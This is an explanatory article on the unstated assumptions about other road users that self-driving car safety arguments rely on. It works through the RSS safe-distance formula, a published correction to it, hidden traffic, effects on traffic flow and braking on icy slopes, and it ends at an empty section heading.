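# Implicit specifications in autonomous driving: what a self-driving car assumes about other road users

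## What is an implicit specification, and why does every self-driving car need one?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. Its makers have to argue that it is safe, and that argument depends on expectations about the world outside the vehicle, such as that the car ahead cannot stop instantly, that tyres grip less on ice, and that people on the pavement will not throw themselves into traffic. An *implicit specification* is an expectation about the world or other people that a safety requirement depends on but does not state. Regulators now have a direct interest in these expectations. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a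 shared method for validating vehicles.

A car in the middle lane of a full motorway, with traffic ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot rule out a crash whatever it does. If it brakes, the lorry behind may run into it; if it holds its speed, the van alongside may swerve. Engineers call the vehicle whose safety they are analysing the *ego vehicle*, and everyone else on or near the road, in a vehicle, on a bicycle or on foot, an *other road user*. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and point out that an ego vehicle in this position has no such action. Every highway with more than two lanes produces this position, so forbidding it, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

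The makers can promise only that if other road users behave within these limits, the ego vehicle will not cause a collision. The condition is the *assumption*, and the promised result is the *guarantee*. Computer scientists call the pair an assume-guarantee contract, and *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes the link between the two as causal, meaning that if the surroundings satisfy the assumption, the vehicle will satisfy the guarantee. If the assumption is false, the contract guarantees nothing, and there may or may not be a crash.

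Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a company cannot skip the conditions and simply count crashes. By their figures, human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. They expect society to demand that a self-driving system be a thousand times safer, and showing this would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles. Changing even one line of the planning code would restart the count. They were proposing a rival method, however, and by the same arithmetic a company that aimed only to match human drivers would need about thirty million miles. Even a complete count supports a forecast only if next year's roads and drivers resemble those in the sample, which is another assumption about the world.

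### Requirements and assumptions

The software engineering paper *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes requirements from specifications using the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The *requirement* is a condition in the world that the customer wants: nobody gets in without paying. The *specification* describes only what the controlling computer does at its interface with the world, which here means when it locks and unlocks the barrier. To derive the specification from the requirement, an engineer needs facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the computer does.

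The computer can register coins and pushes on the barrier, but it cannot detect a visitor entering or make anyone insert a coin. Since nobody can enter without pushing first, entries will never outnumber coins as long as pushes never do. A locked barrier will not move, so once a push has used up the last coin, the computer must lock the barrier before the next push. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the computer has 760 milliseconds to lock it. That number in the specification comes entirely from the damper. Without the damper, the same program may let people in without paying, even when it runs without a fault.

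Jackson (1997) states the general rule in *The meaning of requirements* that the requirement must follow from the specification together with the statements about the environment, "with no further knowledge of the environment". If the deduction needs anything else, the written description is incomplete.

For a car on a motorway, the requirement might be that the ego vehicle never runs into the car ahead. The specification might be that whenever the gap falls below a certain length, the ego vehicle brakes at least so hard after at most so long a delay. The delay between a hazard appearing and the vehicle or person starting to act on it is the *response time*, and the smallest gap from which a collision can still be avoided, if the assumptions hold, is the *safe distance*. The specification does not yield the requirement by itself. The car ahead must also not brake harder than some limit, it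 must not reverse, and the road must let the ego vehicle's tyres deliver the braking. An implicit specification is a statement that belongs on this last list and that nobody has put there. (The name sits a little awkwardly with Jackson and Zave's usage, since in their terms it describes the environment and forms no part of the machine's specification.)

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* shows how such a gap does harm, using the example of a handbrake that software should release when the driver wants to set off. The software cannot detect this intention, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. This works as long as the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds it up, so the software releases the brake, as specified, even though the driver does not want to move. Van Lamsweerde suggests that an Airbus A320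 accident in the rain at Warsaw may have happened in a similar way, because the braking logic relied on the wheels turning whenever the aircraft was moving along the runway, and they may not turn when the tyres ride up on a film of water.

Engineers write down some of their assumptions, especially in the *operational design domain* (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting, as well as other road users and traffic. A narrower ODD requires fewer assumptions. Simon Burton of Bosch, writing in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), recommends starting with a restricted set of situations and widening it as confidence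 grows, because nobody can fully specify a car's environment at design time. Burton also warns that restrictions add requirements, since a system that may drive only in good light has to keep measuring the light. Even a narrow ODD cannot exclude a driver in the next lane who is looking at a phone.

### Four kinds of expectation

Some expectations behind a safety argument deserve much more trust than others. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes natural laws, which always hold, from descriptions of the world that may fail and from behaviour that people should show but no machine can enforce. For driving, it helps to split the last group into what people do because of rules and customs and what they do because of what they want. The four resulting kinds of expectation concern physics, the limits of machines, rules and customs, and human motives.

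Assumptions based on physics are the firmest. A tyre can push against the road only so hard before it slides, which limits how sharply any driver can brake or steer. The limit depends on the *friction coefficient*, the ratio of the greatest grip force to the force pressing the tyre on the road. An engineer has to choose a value for this coefficient, and that value can be wrong for a particular road at a particular time. The value for dry asphalt, for example, is too high if there is black ice or spilt diesel.

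The limits of machines are nearly as solid but vary from one machine to the next. The car ahead cannot stop from motorway speed within its own length, because its brakes are not powerful enough. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the following car cannot know the front car's exact braking mechanism, and that the braking limit it assumes may be lower than what the front car can physically achieve. A car that hits a stationary lorry also stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. Engineers also leave unstated the limits of the ego vehicle's own brakes and sensors. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than in work on feasibility and performance. The survey suggests that the connection between reliable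 perception and safety may often stay implicit.

Then there are rules and customs, such as keeping to a lane or stopping at a red light. People break them every day, by mistake or on purpose. Customs also vary from city to city, and self-driving cars may change them. Jackson insists that engineers need facts that will hold once the machine is in use, and says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

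Researchers differ on how far a self-driving car can assume that others will obey traffic law. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, each vehicle drives responsibly on the assumption that the others in its area obey the traffic regulations. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes a weaker axiom, that others will often follow the traffic laws but not always. The weaker axiom describes real roads more accurately, but it is much harder to use because "often" rules out no particular manoeuvre. For example, it cannot support a proof that needs a van to stay in its lane for the next two seconds.

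When nothing else rules out a dangerous action, a self-driving car has to rely on assumptions about human motives. A pedestrian at the kerb could step into traffic at any moment, but this is unlikely because the pedestrian does not want to get hurt. The 2019 paper includes a similar axiom, that other agents will not act so as to make a collision inevitable. The wish to stay alive is probably more dependable than obedience to signals, but it only helps people avoid dangers they have noticed. A child running after a ball wants to live but has not seen the car, and a drunk may have seen it but misjudged its speed. The assumption also fails for the few people who intend to step in front of a car.

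The expectations an engineer can be most confident in, those based on physics and the limits of machines, rule out the least behaviour. Under these alone, the van alongside could enter the ego vehicle's lane almost at once. Motorway driving is possible because the van's driver is also expected to keep to a lane and to want to avoid a crash, but these are the two kinds of expectation an engineer can be least confident in.

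### Assuming too little, assuming too much

Suppose the engineers assume only that other road users obey the laws of physics. For each one they work out the *reachable set*, all the places that road user could be at a given time under the stated assumptions. With so few assumptions, the sets soon cover the whole road and leave the ego vehicle nowhere to go. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the extreme case for a single lane, where the car ahead might brake with unlimited force. The car behind must then treat it as already stopped, which makes normal traffic impossible. They also describe a milder case, in which a careful car changes lane only if no other driver would have to adjust, and they say such a car would block traffic in most societies.

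A vehicle's *permissiveness* is how freely it may move without breaking its safety constraints, and losing it does more than inconvenience the passengers. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of the limits of driverless cars on city streets, describes a vehicle that hit nothing but made a fallback stop that got in the way of a time-critical emergency. A car that stops whenever its assumptions no longer hold is still assuming that the place where it stops is harmless.

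The opposite mistake is to assume so much that the proof no longer applies to real roads. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on pairing a machine-learning driver with a simpler safety layer, bases its guarantee on the assumption, taken from earlier work, that all obstacles stand still. The paper argues that an obstacle moving away from the ego vehicle only adds to the room for stopping, so the guarantee still applies on highways where a barrier separates the oncoming traffic. It leaves crossing and adversarial road users as an open problem. The argument is reasonable for the car ahead, but a car that cuts in from the next lane is not moving away, so even the highway case seems to need a further assumption that nobody cuts in too close. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, and one can prove any requirement from them. Van Lamsweerde's version of the deduction therefore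 requires the statements to be consistent.

Most real choices fall in between, and each one trades one error for the other. If engineers assume that the car ahead might brake harder, fewer drivers will brake harder than assumed, but the ego vehicle must leave a longer gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses such limits as numbers and prescribes a *proper response*, which is what a road user must do once the gap is smaller than the safe distance. In presenting its standard 2846, the engineering body IEEE (2022) calls for assumptions that cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", roughly what is possible and happens at a credible rate, without constraining the vehicle more than necessary.

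### Why the expectations stay unstated

Human drivers already strike this balance by relying on their experience of what others tend to do. The IEEE presentation raises the question of whether a driver following another car really allows for sudden maximum braking, or expects a pedestrian to leap sideways into the road without warning. Drivers seldom put their assumptions about others into words because anyone they might tell has the same experience.

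Traffic law depends on this shared background. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, observe that rulebooks such as the British Highway Code were written for people to interpret. Replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout leaves the text just as ambiguous. In a driving test, a human examiner resolves the ambiguity by applying a personal reading of the rules and watching for violations of it. The legal term "reasonable care" similarly relies on human interpretation.

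*The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, warns that engineers who know a field well can be misled by its tacit assumptions and overlook points so obvious to experts that nobody mentions them. This risk must be especially high in driving, since most of the people who design and review an ADS probably drive.

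A computer program has no such background unless somebody supplies it. Training on human driving may supply some, but a verifier, the person or program that checks a safety argument, cannot use an expectation that nobody has written down. Jackson and Zave likewise require engineers to describe explicitly any environment property they mean to exploit. People can dispute and measure a written expectation, and testers can look for traffic that violates it. Engineers can also build a *runtime monitor*, software that checks during driving whether a stated condition still holds and reacts when it doesn't, for example when the car ahead brakes harder than they assumed.

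A self-driving car's design implies expectations about other road users even if nobody wrote them down. One example involves *occlusion*, when an object such as a building or a parked van blocks the car's view. There may be nothing behind the van, or there may be a child or a cyclist about to pull out. A planning program that includes nothing about hidden road users will still pass the van at some speed, and that speed is safe for some of these possibilities and too fast for others.

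## How does a safety proof use expectations about other drivers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that a car could calculate how fast to pass the van, or how far to stay behind the car ahead, from written expectations about other drivers. They started from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Under its duty of care, people must take "reasonable care" when they do something that could hurt others. Courts clarify what this means for drivers case by case, after accidents, and the answer changes as customs change. Careful drivers prepare for the worst case they consider reasonable. RSS defines "reasonable" numerically, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present the result as one interpretation of the duty of care.

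They also wanted an interpretation that a verifier could check. This is difficult because a harmless-looking manoeuvre can lead, many seconds later, to a crash that is the ego vehicle's fault, and nobody can follow up every possible future. Their solution was to define care so that a car that is safe now, and reacts in a fixed way whenever it stops being safe, never causes a crash later. They began with five common-sense rules:

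1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not force your way into a gap that is too small.
3. Do not insist on your priority when others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where something limits your view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

Few of these appear in traffic law in a form that a computer could apply. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel when it owned Mobileye, separates explicit rules, such as speed limits, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance. What counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy. The third rule shows why a car needs both kinds. A green light gives the ego vehicle priority, but the ego vehicle must still brake if another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to stop.

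### The safe distance

The first rule is the easiest to express mathematically. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car, the leader, on a single-lane road. The worst the leader can reasonably do is brake hard without warning. The ego vehicle may be speeding up at that moment, and it needs time to react before it also brakes. Both cars then slow to a stop.

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, works differently from RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) explain in *Vision Zero* that these systems typically act when a collision is one or two seconds away at the current speeds. If the car in front is doing 9.99 m/s and the car behind 10 m/s, a gap of three centimetres counts as safe, because closing it would take three seconds. Such a system in effect assumes that the car in front will keep its speed, whereas RSS assumes only a limit on how hard that car can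 brake.

Write *v* for the ego vehicle's speed and *u* for the leader's. Let ρ be the response time, *a* the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during it, *b* the weakest braking the ego vehicle will apply afterwards, and *B* the strongest braking expected from the leader. Then

safe distance = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms add up how far the ego vehicle travels before it stops, and the last subtracts how far the leader travels. For example, let both cars be doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s. During that time the ego vehicle may accelerate by up to 3 m/s², and afterwards it brakes by at least 6 m/s², losing 6 m/s of speed every second. The leader brakes by at most 8 m/s².

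| Term | Metres | What it measures | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*ρ | 15.0 | Ego travel at its starting speed before it brakes | Sensors and software react within 0.5 s |
| ½*a*ρ² | 0.4 | Extra travel if the ego vehicle was speeding up | It accelerates by no more than 3 m/s² |
| (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) | 82.7 | Ego braking distance from 31.5 m/s | Its brakes and the road deliver at least 6 m/s² |
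| *u*²/(2*B*) | −56.3 | Leader's braking distance | The leader brakes by no more than 8 m/s² |

The total is about 42 m. The first three assumptions concern the ego vehicle, whose makers can test its brakes and software, although its braking also depends on the road's grip. The fourth concerns the leader, which is someone else's car. If the leader might brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 53 m. With no limit on the leader's braking, the last term disappears and the safe distance is about 98 m. Changing this one assumption can therefore more than double the gap, even though the cars, speeds and road stay the same.

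The ego vehicle has no reliable way to find out how hard the car ahead can brake. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an Intel-funded analysis of RSS, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out that better brakes, better tyres or even a driver with stronger legs can make a car brake harder than it did when it left the factory. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²), but a few on public roads probably can. Weast notes that a car that had to guarantee it would never hit the one ahead would have to assume that every car it followed could brake as hard as a race car.

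### The proof

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. In its proper response, the ego vehicle may do anything during the response time except accelerate by more than *a*. After that, it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not set off.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never run into the car ahead. They show that the car starts out safe and that it always gets from one safe moment to the next without a crash.

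1. When the ego vehicle first sets off, the gap is safe, because the proper response forbids setting off otherwise. This step assumes that the leader has not rolled back into it already.
2. From then on, either the gap stays safe for ever or there is a first moment when it becomes too short. No crash can happen before that moment, because the gap has to become too short before it can reach zero. This step assumes that no car drops into the gap from another lane.
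3. At that first moment, the gap is only just shorter than the safe distance. The ego vehicle begins its proper response, and by the definition of safe distance this is enough to avoid a crash. This step assumes that the leader brakes by at most *B* and does not reverse, that the ego vehicle reacts within ρ, and that it can brake by at least *b*.
4. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the ego vehicle stops and waits until it is. The argument then repeats from step 2.

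Step 3 depends on other road users more often than the other steps do. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a boulder that falls onto the road in front of the leader and stops it far more abruptly than its brakes could. In the worked example, if the leader stopped instantly, an ego vehicle 42 m behind could still hit it at about 26 m/s (94 km/h), even if it carried out the proper response exactly.

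RSS handles the van in the next lane with a similar calculation for sideways movement. It replaces the vague expectation that the van's driver will keep to a lane with a limit on how sharply the van can move sideways. Each vehicle may accelerate towards the other up to a set limit during the response time, and must then bring its sideways speed back to zero. A situation is dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways gaps are both too short, since the vehicles cannot collide otherwise. The ego vehicle responds in whichever direction became unsafe last.

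On a busy road, the ego vehicle makes these calculations separately for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest result. This works only because the duties never conflict. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between a braking leader and a tailgater would have to brake and accelerate at once. RSS avoids this by making the rear driver alone responsible for the gap, but the ego vehicle must therefore rely on the driver behind it to keep a safe distance.

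The fifth rule applies when another driver fails to respond properly. The ego vehicle predicts that the other car will keep its current acceleration, and it swerves or brakes if doing so would avoid a crash without breaking its duties to anyone else. This prediction is weaker support than a braking limit because it covers only what the other driver will probably do, and the manoeuvre may fail if the driver does something else.

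### When the follower has better brakes

The safe-distance formula contains an error because it compares only where the two cars stop. The self-driving car's calculated stopping point can be behind the car ahead even when the two would collide before stopping. Koopman and colleagues found this by modelling the braking of both cars.

For example, with a response time of zero, an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² stops after 3 seconds and 45 m. A leader travelling at 20 m/s and braking at only 4 m/s² stops after 5 seconds and 50 m. The formula gives a minimum gap of 45 − 50 = −5 m, which counts as zero, so it would allow the ego vehicle to be touching the leader's bumper while travelling 10 m/s faster. But the ego vehicle stays faster for the first 1.7 seconds and gains about 8.3 m on the leader in that time, so any shorter initial gap ends in a crash.

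The cause is an assumption that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make while deriving the formula, that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Under this assumption, the leader is always the slower car once the two speeds are equal, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, and it is right to check the final positions. But neither their definition of safe distance nor the formal statement of the formula includes this condition. They also suggest a higher value of *b* for robotic cars, which can brake better than a typical human driver, and this makes the condition more likely to fail. The problem affects only the formula. The definition of safe distance rules out a collision at any point, and the induction uses only the definition, so the proof still works for a car that calculates the distance correctly.

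Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by adding a second calculation for cases where the ego vehicle brakes harder than the leader and is still faster when the response time ends. They add the distance the ego vehicle gains on the leader during the response time to the distance it gains from then until their speeds are equal. The safe distance is the larger of this sum and the original formula's result. If the ego vehicle is faster by *D* when the response time ends, the second part of the sum is *D*²/(2(*b* − *B*)). In the example, *D* is 10 m/s and *b* − *B* is 6 m/s², which gives the missing 8.3 m.

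Jin (2025) proves in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* that the final positions are always enough if the follower brakes no harder than the leader. They are not enough if the follower brakes harder, starts at least as fast and stops first. The conditions that Koopman and colleagues give do not mention which car stops first, and their repair, taken literally, sometimes requires a larger gap than necessary. This wastes road space but does not cause crashes. If the leader in the example were doing only 5 m/s, it would stop long before the ego vehicle, and a gap of 42 m would be enough, but the repaired formula would give about 52 m.

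### Traffic the car cannot see

The ego vehicle cannot respond to a danger it has not seen, so the fourth rule needs further assumptions. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to pull out of a side road where a building blocks its view. If it had to allow for hidden cars moving at any speed, it could never go, because a fast enough car could always come from farther away than it can see and hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues solve this by defining "unreasonable situations" that the ego vehicle may assume will not happen. It must prepare for any other situation that might be hidden.

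Their Definition 24, on unreasonable speed, gives each place on the map a lowest and a highest speed, based on the layout and on who has priority. The ego vehicle may assume that hidden traffic keeps within this range. As a simplified example, suppose the ego vehicle needs 4 seconds to cross a road and can see 60 m along it, and the other driver will not brake. A hidden car at 54 km/h (15 m/s) covers exactly 60 m in 4 seconds, so the ego vehicle just gets clear. A car at 60 km/h arrives after 3.6 seconds and hits it. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, an assumed maximum of 54 km/h allows for only slight speeding. To be safe from a car at twice the limit, the ego vehicle would need to see about 111 m.

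A real car could cross while seeing less of the road if it relied on the other driver to brake. But it would then be assuming that the driver is paying attention and will react in time.

Definition 24 also limits sideways speed. The ego vehicle may assume that a car hidden behind a parked bus will not swing out quickly. Without this assumption, it would have to slow down a great deal for every parked bus. Under RSS, drivers must also behave as others may assume they will, so that they do not create unreasonable situations themselves. Someone on the main road who approaches a blind junction faster than the assumed maximum is breaking the rules of RSS.

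Definition 25 rules out situations that nobody could have reached by responding properly. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car on the motorway and cannot see whether there is a stationary vehicle just ahead of it. From 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 45 m to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s², so guarding against this possibility would mean always staying at least 45 m behind the leader. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. Definition 25 lets the ego vehicle assume that the leader would already be braking if there were a stationary car close ahead.

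The ego vehicle is then using the leader as a sensor, which works only if the leader's driver is watching the road. If the driver notices the stationary car late and swerves around it, the ego vehicle may have no room to stop or swerve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is clearly responsible for the resulting crash. The ego vehicle was entitled to its assumption, and the driver who broke the rules did not hit anyone.

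### If everyone complied

The best-known result about RSS is that no collisions can occur if all road users follow its rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". The proof for a single car assumes that the driver in front keeps within certain limits, which that driver might not do. In the result for all road users, those limits are duties, so a front driver must not brake harder than *B* while the gap behind is too short. The assumptions then hold because the theorem supposes that everyone obeys them.

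The theorem shows that the rules are consistent and complete enough that drivers who obey them never crash into one another. A rulebook without this property would be badly flawed. If a collision happens, somebody must have broken a rule, although with hidden traffic it may not be one of the drivers who collided. But the theorem does not show that real drivers comply, or how many crashes there would be if a few did not. According to Weast, human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of stopping if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.

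The theorem also covers only driving decisions. In 2018, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues changed the slogan to "utopia is (almost) possible", because brakes can fail, sensors can miss a car and software has bugs. They estimate that if every car enforced RSS, at least 99% of accidents would disappear. This figure comes from their assumption that such failures would happen in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations, not from measurements on the road.

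The proof for hidden traffic also has a gap. When two cars fail to respond to each other because they cannot see each other, the proof relies on the claim that another road user must be blocking the view. This third road user is responding properly to both cars, so each can draw the right conclusions about the other. But the view can also be blocked by a building, which does not respond to traffic. The speed limits in Definition 24 would probably fill the gap, because two drivers who keep to them can each prepare for the other, but the published proof does not include this step.

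Making the braking limit a duty also has drawbacks. If the limit is 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a fallen load breaks the rule, even though most people would want the driver to brake that hard. Koopman and colleagues warn that building too strict a limit into cars would lengthen stopping distances and cause more crashes of other kinds, such as single-car crashes. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes a related objection that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from its proper response and other road users benefit.

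### Would these distances hold up traffic?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended RSS to preserve the normal flow of traffic, but their proof does not cover flow. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the same safe-distance rule to aircraft in urban air corridors, notes that the rule assures safety but that its effect on traffic flow is not guaranteed.

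The worked example is a rough estimate for a motorway. Jin collects typical values from the literature on human driving, including a time gap of 1.6 seconds. At 30 m/s, these values put the fronts of successive cars 55 m apart, or about 50 m between bumpers if each car is 5 m long. A lane of such drivers carries about 1,960 cars an hour. The table shows the equivalent figures if every car keeps exactly the RSS distance, with the same response time and ego braking as before.

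| Strongest braking assumed for the leader | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,310 |
| 9 m/s² | 48 m | 2,040 |
| 10 m/s² | 53 m | 1,860 |
| No limit | 98 m | 1,050 |

On these figures, RSS fits human traffic as long as the assumed braking limit is not much above 9 m/s², which is about what Jin gives for emergency braking on a dry road. But the comparison favours RSS in two ways. If motorway drivers keep much less than 45 m, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say, RSS cars will leave more space than the drivers around them, and some of those drivers will probably move into it. Also, the RSS distance is a minimum. A car that kept exactly to it would have to brake at 6 m/s² or more whenever the gap stayed too short for longer than the response time, so in practice it needs a margin. *Vision Zero* proposes braking that builds up gradually, which is more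 comfortable, but a car that brakes this way takes longer to stop, so it needs a longer gap.

*ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It compares them with an idealised limit in which vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. In that limit, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes would need no gap. About half of the 42 m in the worked example comes from RSS's assumption that the leader will brake harder than the ego vehicle. If RSS also assumed braking of 8 m/s² for the ego vehicle, the safe distance would fall to about 21 m. The ego vehicle's half-second reaction time accounts for 15 m of this, and the possibility that it speeds up during that time accounts for the other 6 m.

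A safety proof need not require a longer gap than its assumptions make necessary. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) works out exactly which combinations of gap and speed are safe when the leader may brake as hard as possible at any time, then extends the result by induction to a whole line of vehicles. If a gap calculated this way still seems too long, it can be shortened only by changing the assumed limits or the vehicles themselves.

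Jin tries to combine a safety proof with human-like traffic flow. In the second part of Jin's study, the follower constantly plans for the leader to brake to a halt, but otherwise drives much as people do. The model keeps the usual relation between how densely cars fill a road and how many get through per hour, and Jin proves that it avoids collisions. The proof assumes that the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader. In Jin's numerical example, the follower brakes at no more than a comfortable 1.67 m/s², so the guarantee requires that the leader brake no harder than that. It doesn't cover a leader braking at 9 m/s², and Jin leaves emergencies to later work. One step of the published proof also uses the opposite inequality, that the follower brakes no harder than the leader. As written, the proof therefore works only if the two are equal, unless one adds a condition such as that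 the follower never stops first. Jin's model shows that provable safety and normal flow are compatible when leaders brake gently, but doesn't establish the much stronger claim that they are compatible under emergency braking.

Copying the gaps human drivers leave may also not be right for RSS cars. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) review attempts to set RSS's parameters from recordings of human driving and report that values matching the average driver may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

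A car can keep a gap that suits steady traffic and still disrupt traffic when speeds vary. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a standard car-following model to recorded trajectories of automated and human-driven vehicles. Compared with human drivers, the automated vehicles left longer gaps at low speed and shorter ones at medium and high speed, where they increased the flow. But in most of the conditions examined, they were more likely to amplify gradual changes in the speed of the car ahead. When many automated vehicles followed one another in simulation, these changes grew into lasting waves of slow traffic that travelled backwards along the road. The researchers did not study RSS, but it sets only a minimum gap and a response for when the gap is too short, leaving the rest of car-following to the designer. Two cars that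 both obey RSS could therefore affect the traffic behind them quite differently.

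## What happens to these expectations on an icy road?

In the worked example, the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more once its response time is over. However strong its brakes are, the car can only slow as quickly as the tyres' grip on the road allows, which on ice may be less than 1 m/s². The proof then no longer applies, even if the car is working properly and everyone else drives well.

### How much braking the road allows

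The friction coefficient, μ, is about 0.8 for good tyres on dry asphalt and can fall to 0.1 or lower on ice. On a flat road the tyres carry the car's whole weight, *mg*, so the braking force can be at most μ*mg*. Dividing by the car's mass, *m*, gives a maximum deceleration of μ*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s².

A downhill slope of angle θ reduces this in two ways. The car presses on the road with a force of only *mg* cos θ, so the greatest grip force falls to μ*mg* cos θ. Gravity also pulls the car down the slope with a force of *mg* sin θ, and the tyres have to cancel this pull before they can slow the car at all. What remains is

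greatest deceleration = *g*(μ cos θ − sin θ)

A car that brakes this hard stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The distances from 50 km/h, not counting the response time, are as follows.

| Road | Stopping distance at μ = 0.8 | Stopping distance at μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 12 m | 98 m |
| 5% downhill | 13 m | 197 m |
| 10% downhill | 14 m | Does not stop |

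On dry asphalt, a 10% downhill slope adds 2 m to the stopping distance. At a friction coefficient of μ = 0.1, a 5% downhill slope doubles the stopping distance. On a 10% slope, gravity pulls the car forward as strongly as the brakes can slow it, so the car keeps its speed however hard it brakes. On a steeper slope, it speeds up.

Gravity helps a car brake uphill, so the minus sign becomes a plus. Suppose a road descends at 10% into a dip and climbs out at 10%, with μ at 0.8 throughout. A leader already climbing can brake at 8.8 m/s², while an ego vehicle still descending can manage only 6.8 m/s². An assumed limit of 8 m/s² on the leader's braking would hold on level ground with these tyres, but not in the dip. Koopman and colleagues add that μ can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot assume a maximum μ unless it also restricts which tyres people fit.

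Bends use up grip too, because the tyres must also provide the sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R* that a car needs to follow a bend of radius *R* at speed *v*. In the simplest model, the braking and sideways accelerations are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side cannot exceed μ*g*. At 50 km/h, a bend with a radius of 50 m requires a sideways acceleration of 3.9 m/s². If μ is 0.8, the car can still brake at 6.8 m/s², so it loses little. If μ is 0.4, it can brake at only about 0.7 m/s², and if μ is below 0.39, it slides out of the bend even without braking.

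This is a problem for RSS, which calculates the lengthways and sideways responses separately. An ego vehicle may have to brake for the car ahead while also stopping its own drift towards a van alongside. The road may provide enough grip for either response alone but not for both together. The assumed limits for the two responses must therefore fit inside the triangle together, which means lowering both on a slippery road.

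### What a car knows about its own brakes

Manufacturers can test the ego vehicle's braking, but the result applies only to that car in its condition on the day of the test. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why the same car may later brake less well. Sustained use can overheat and weaken the brakes (brake fade), and puddles can wet them. Brakes and tyre treads wear down, and cold or overinflated tyres may grip less than expected. The anti-lock and stability systems can also change how hard the car brakes.

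Some of these expectations matter more on dry roads than on ice. A car's braking is limited by its brakes or its grip, whichever is weaker, so brakes at half their normal strength lengthen a stop on dry asphalt but could still lock the wheels on ice. Tyre condition and response time matter on both surfaces. Response time includes sensing, computing and the time the brakes take to build up force, and at 25 m/s each extra tenth of a second adds 2.5 m to the stopping distance.

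A car cannot easily measure its own stopping power, because it can detect the grip limit only when its tyres reach it. If a car has just braked at 3 m/s² without sliding, the friction coefficient μ was at least about 0.3 there, but it could have been 0.35 or 0.9. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could apply its brakes now and then to check them, and say that engineers still have to work out how much of this testing is worthwhile. A test hard enough to find the limit would be unpleasant for passengers and would surprise the driver behind.

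Taking more measurements does not fully solve the problem, because any run of sensor readings has some chance of being badly wrong. Engineers may want the chance of a fatal error below one in a billion per hour, and the car may have to start braking before it can collect enough readings to meet that target.

### Gaps from 1 metre to 727 metres

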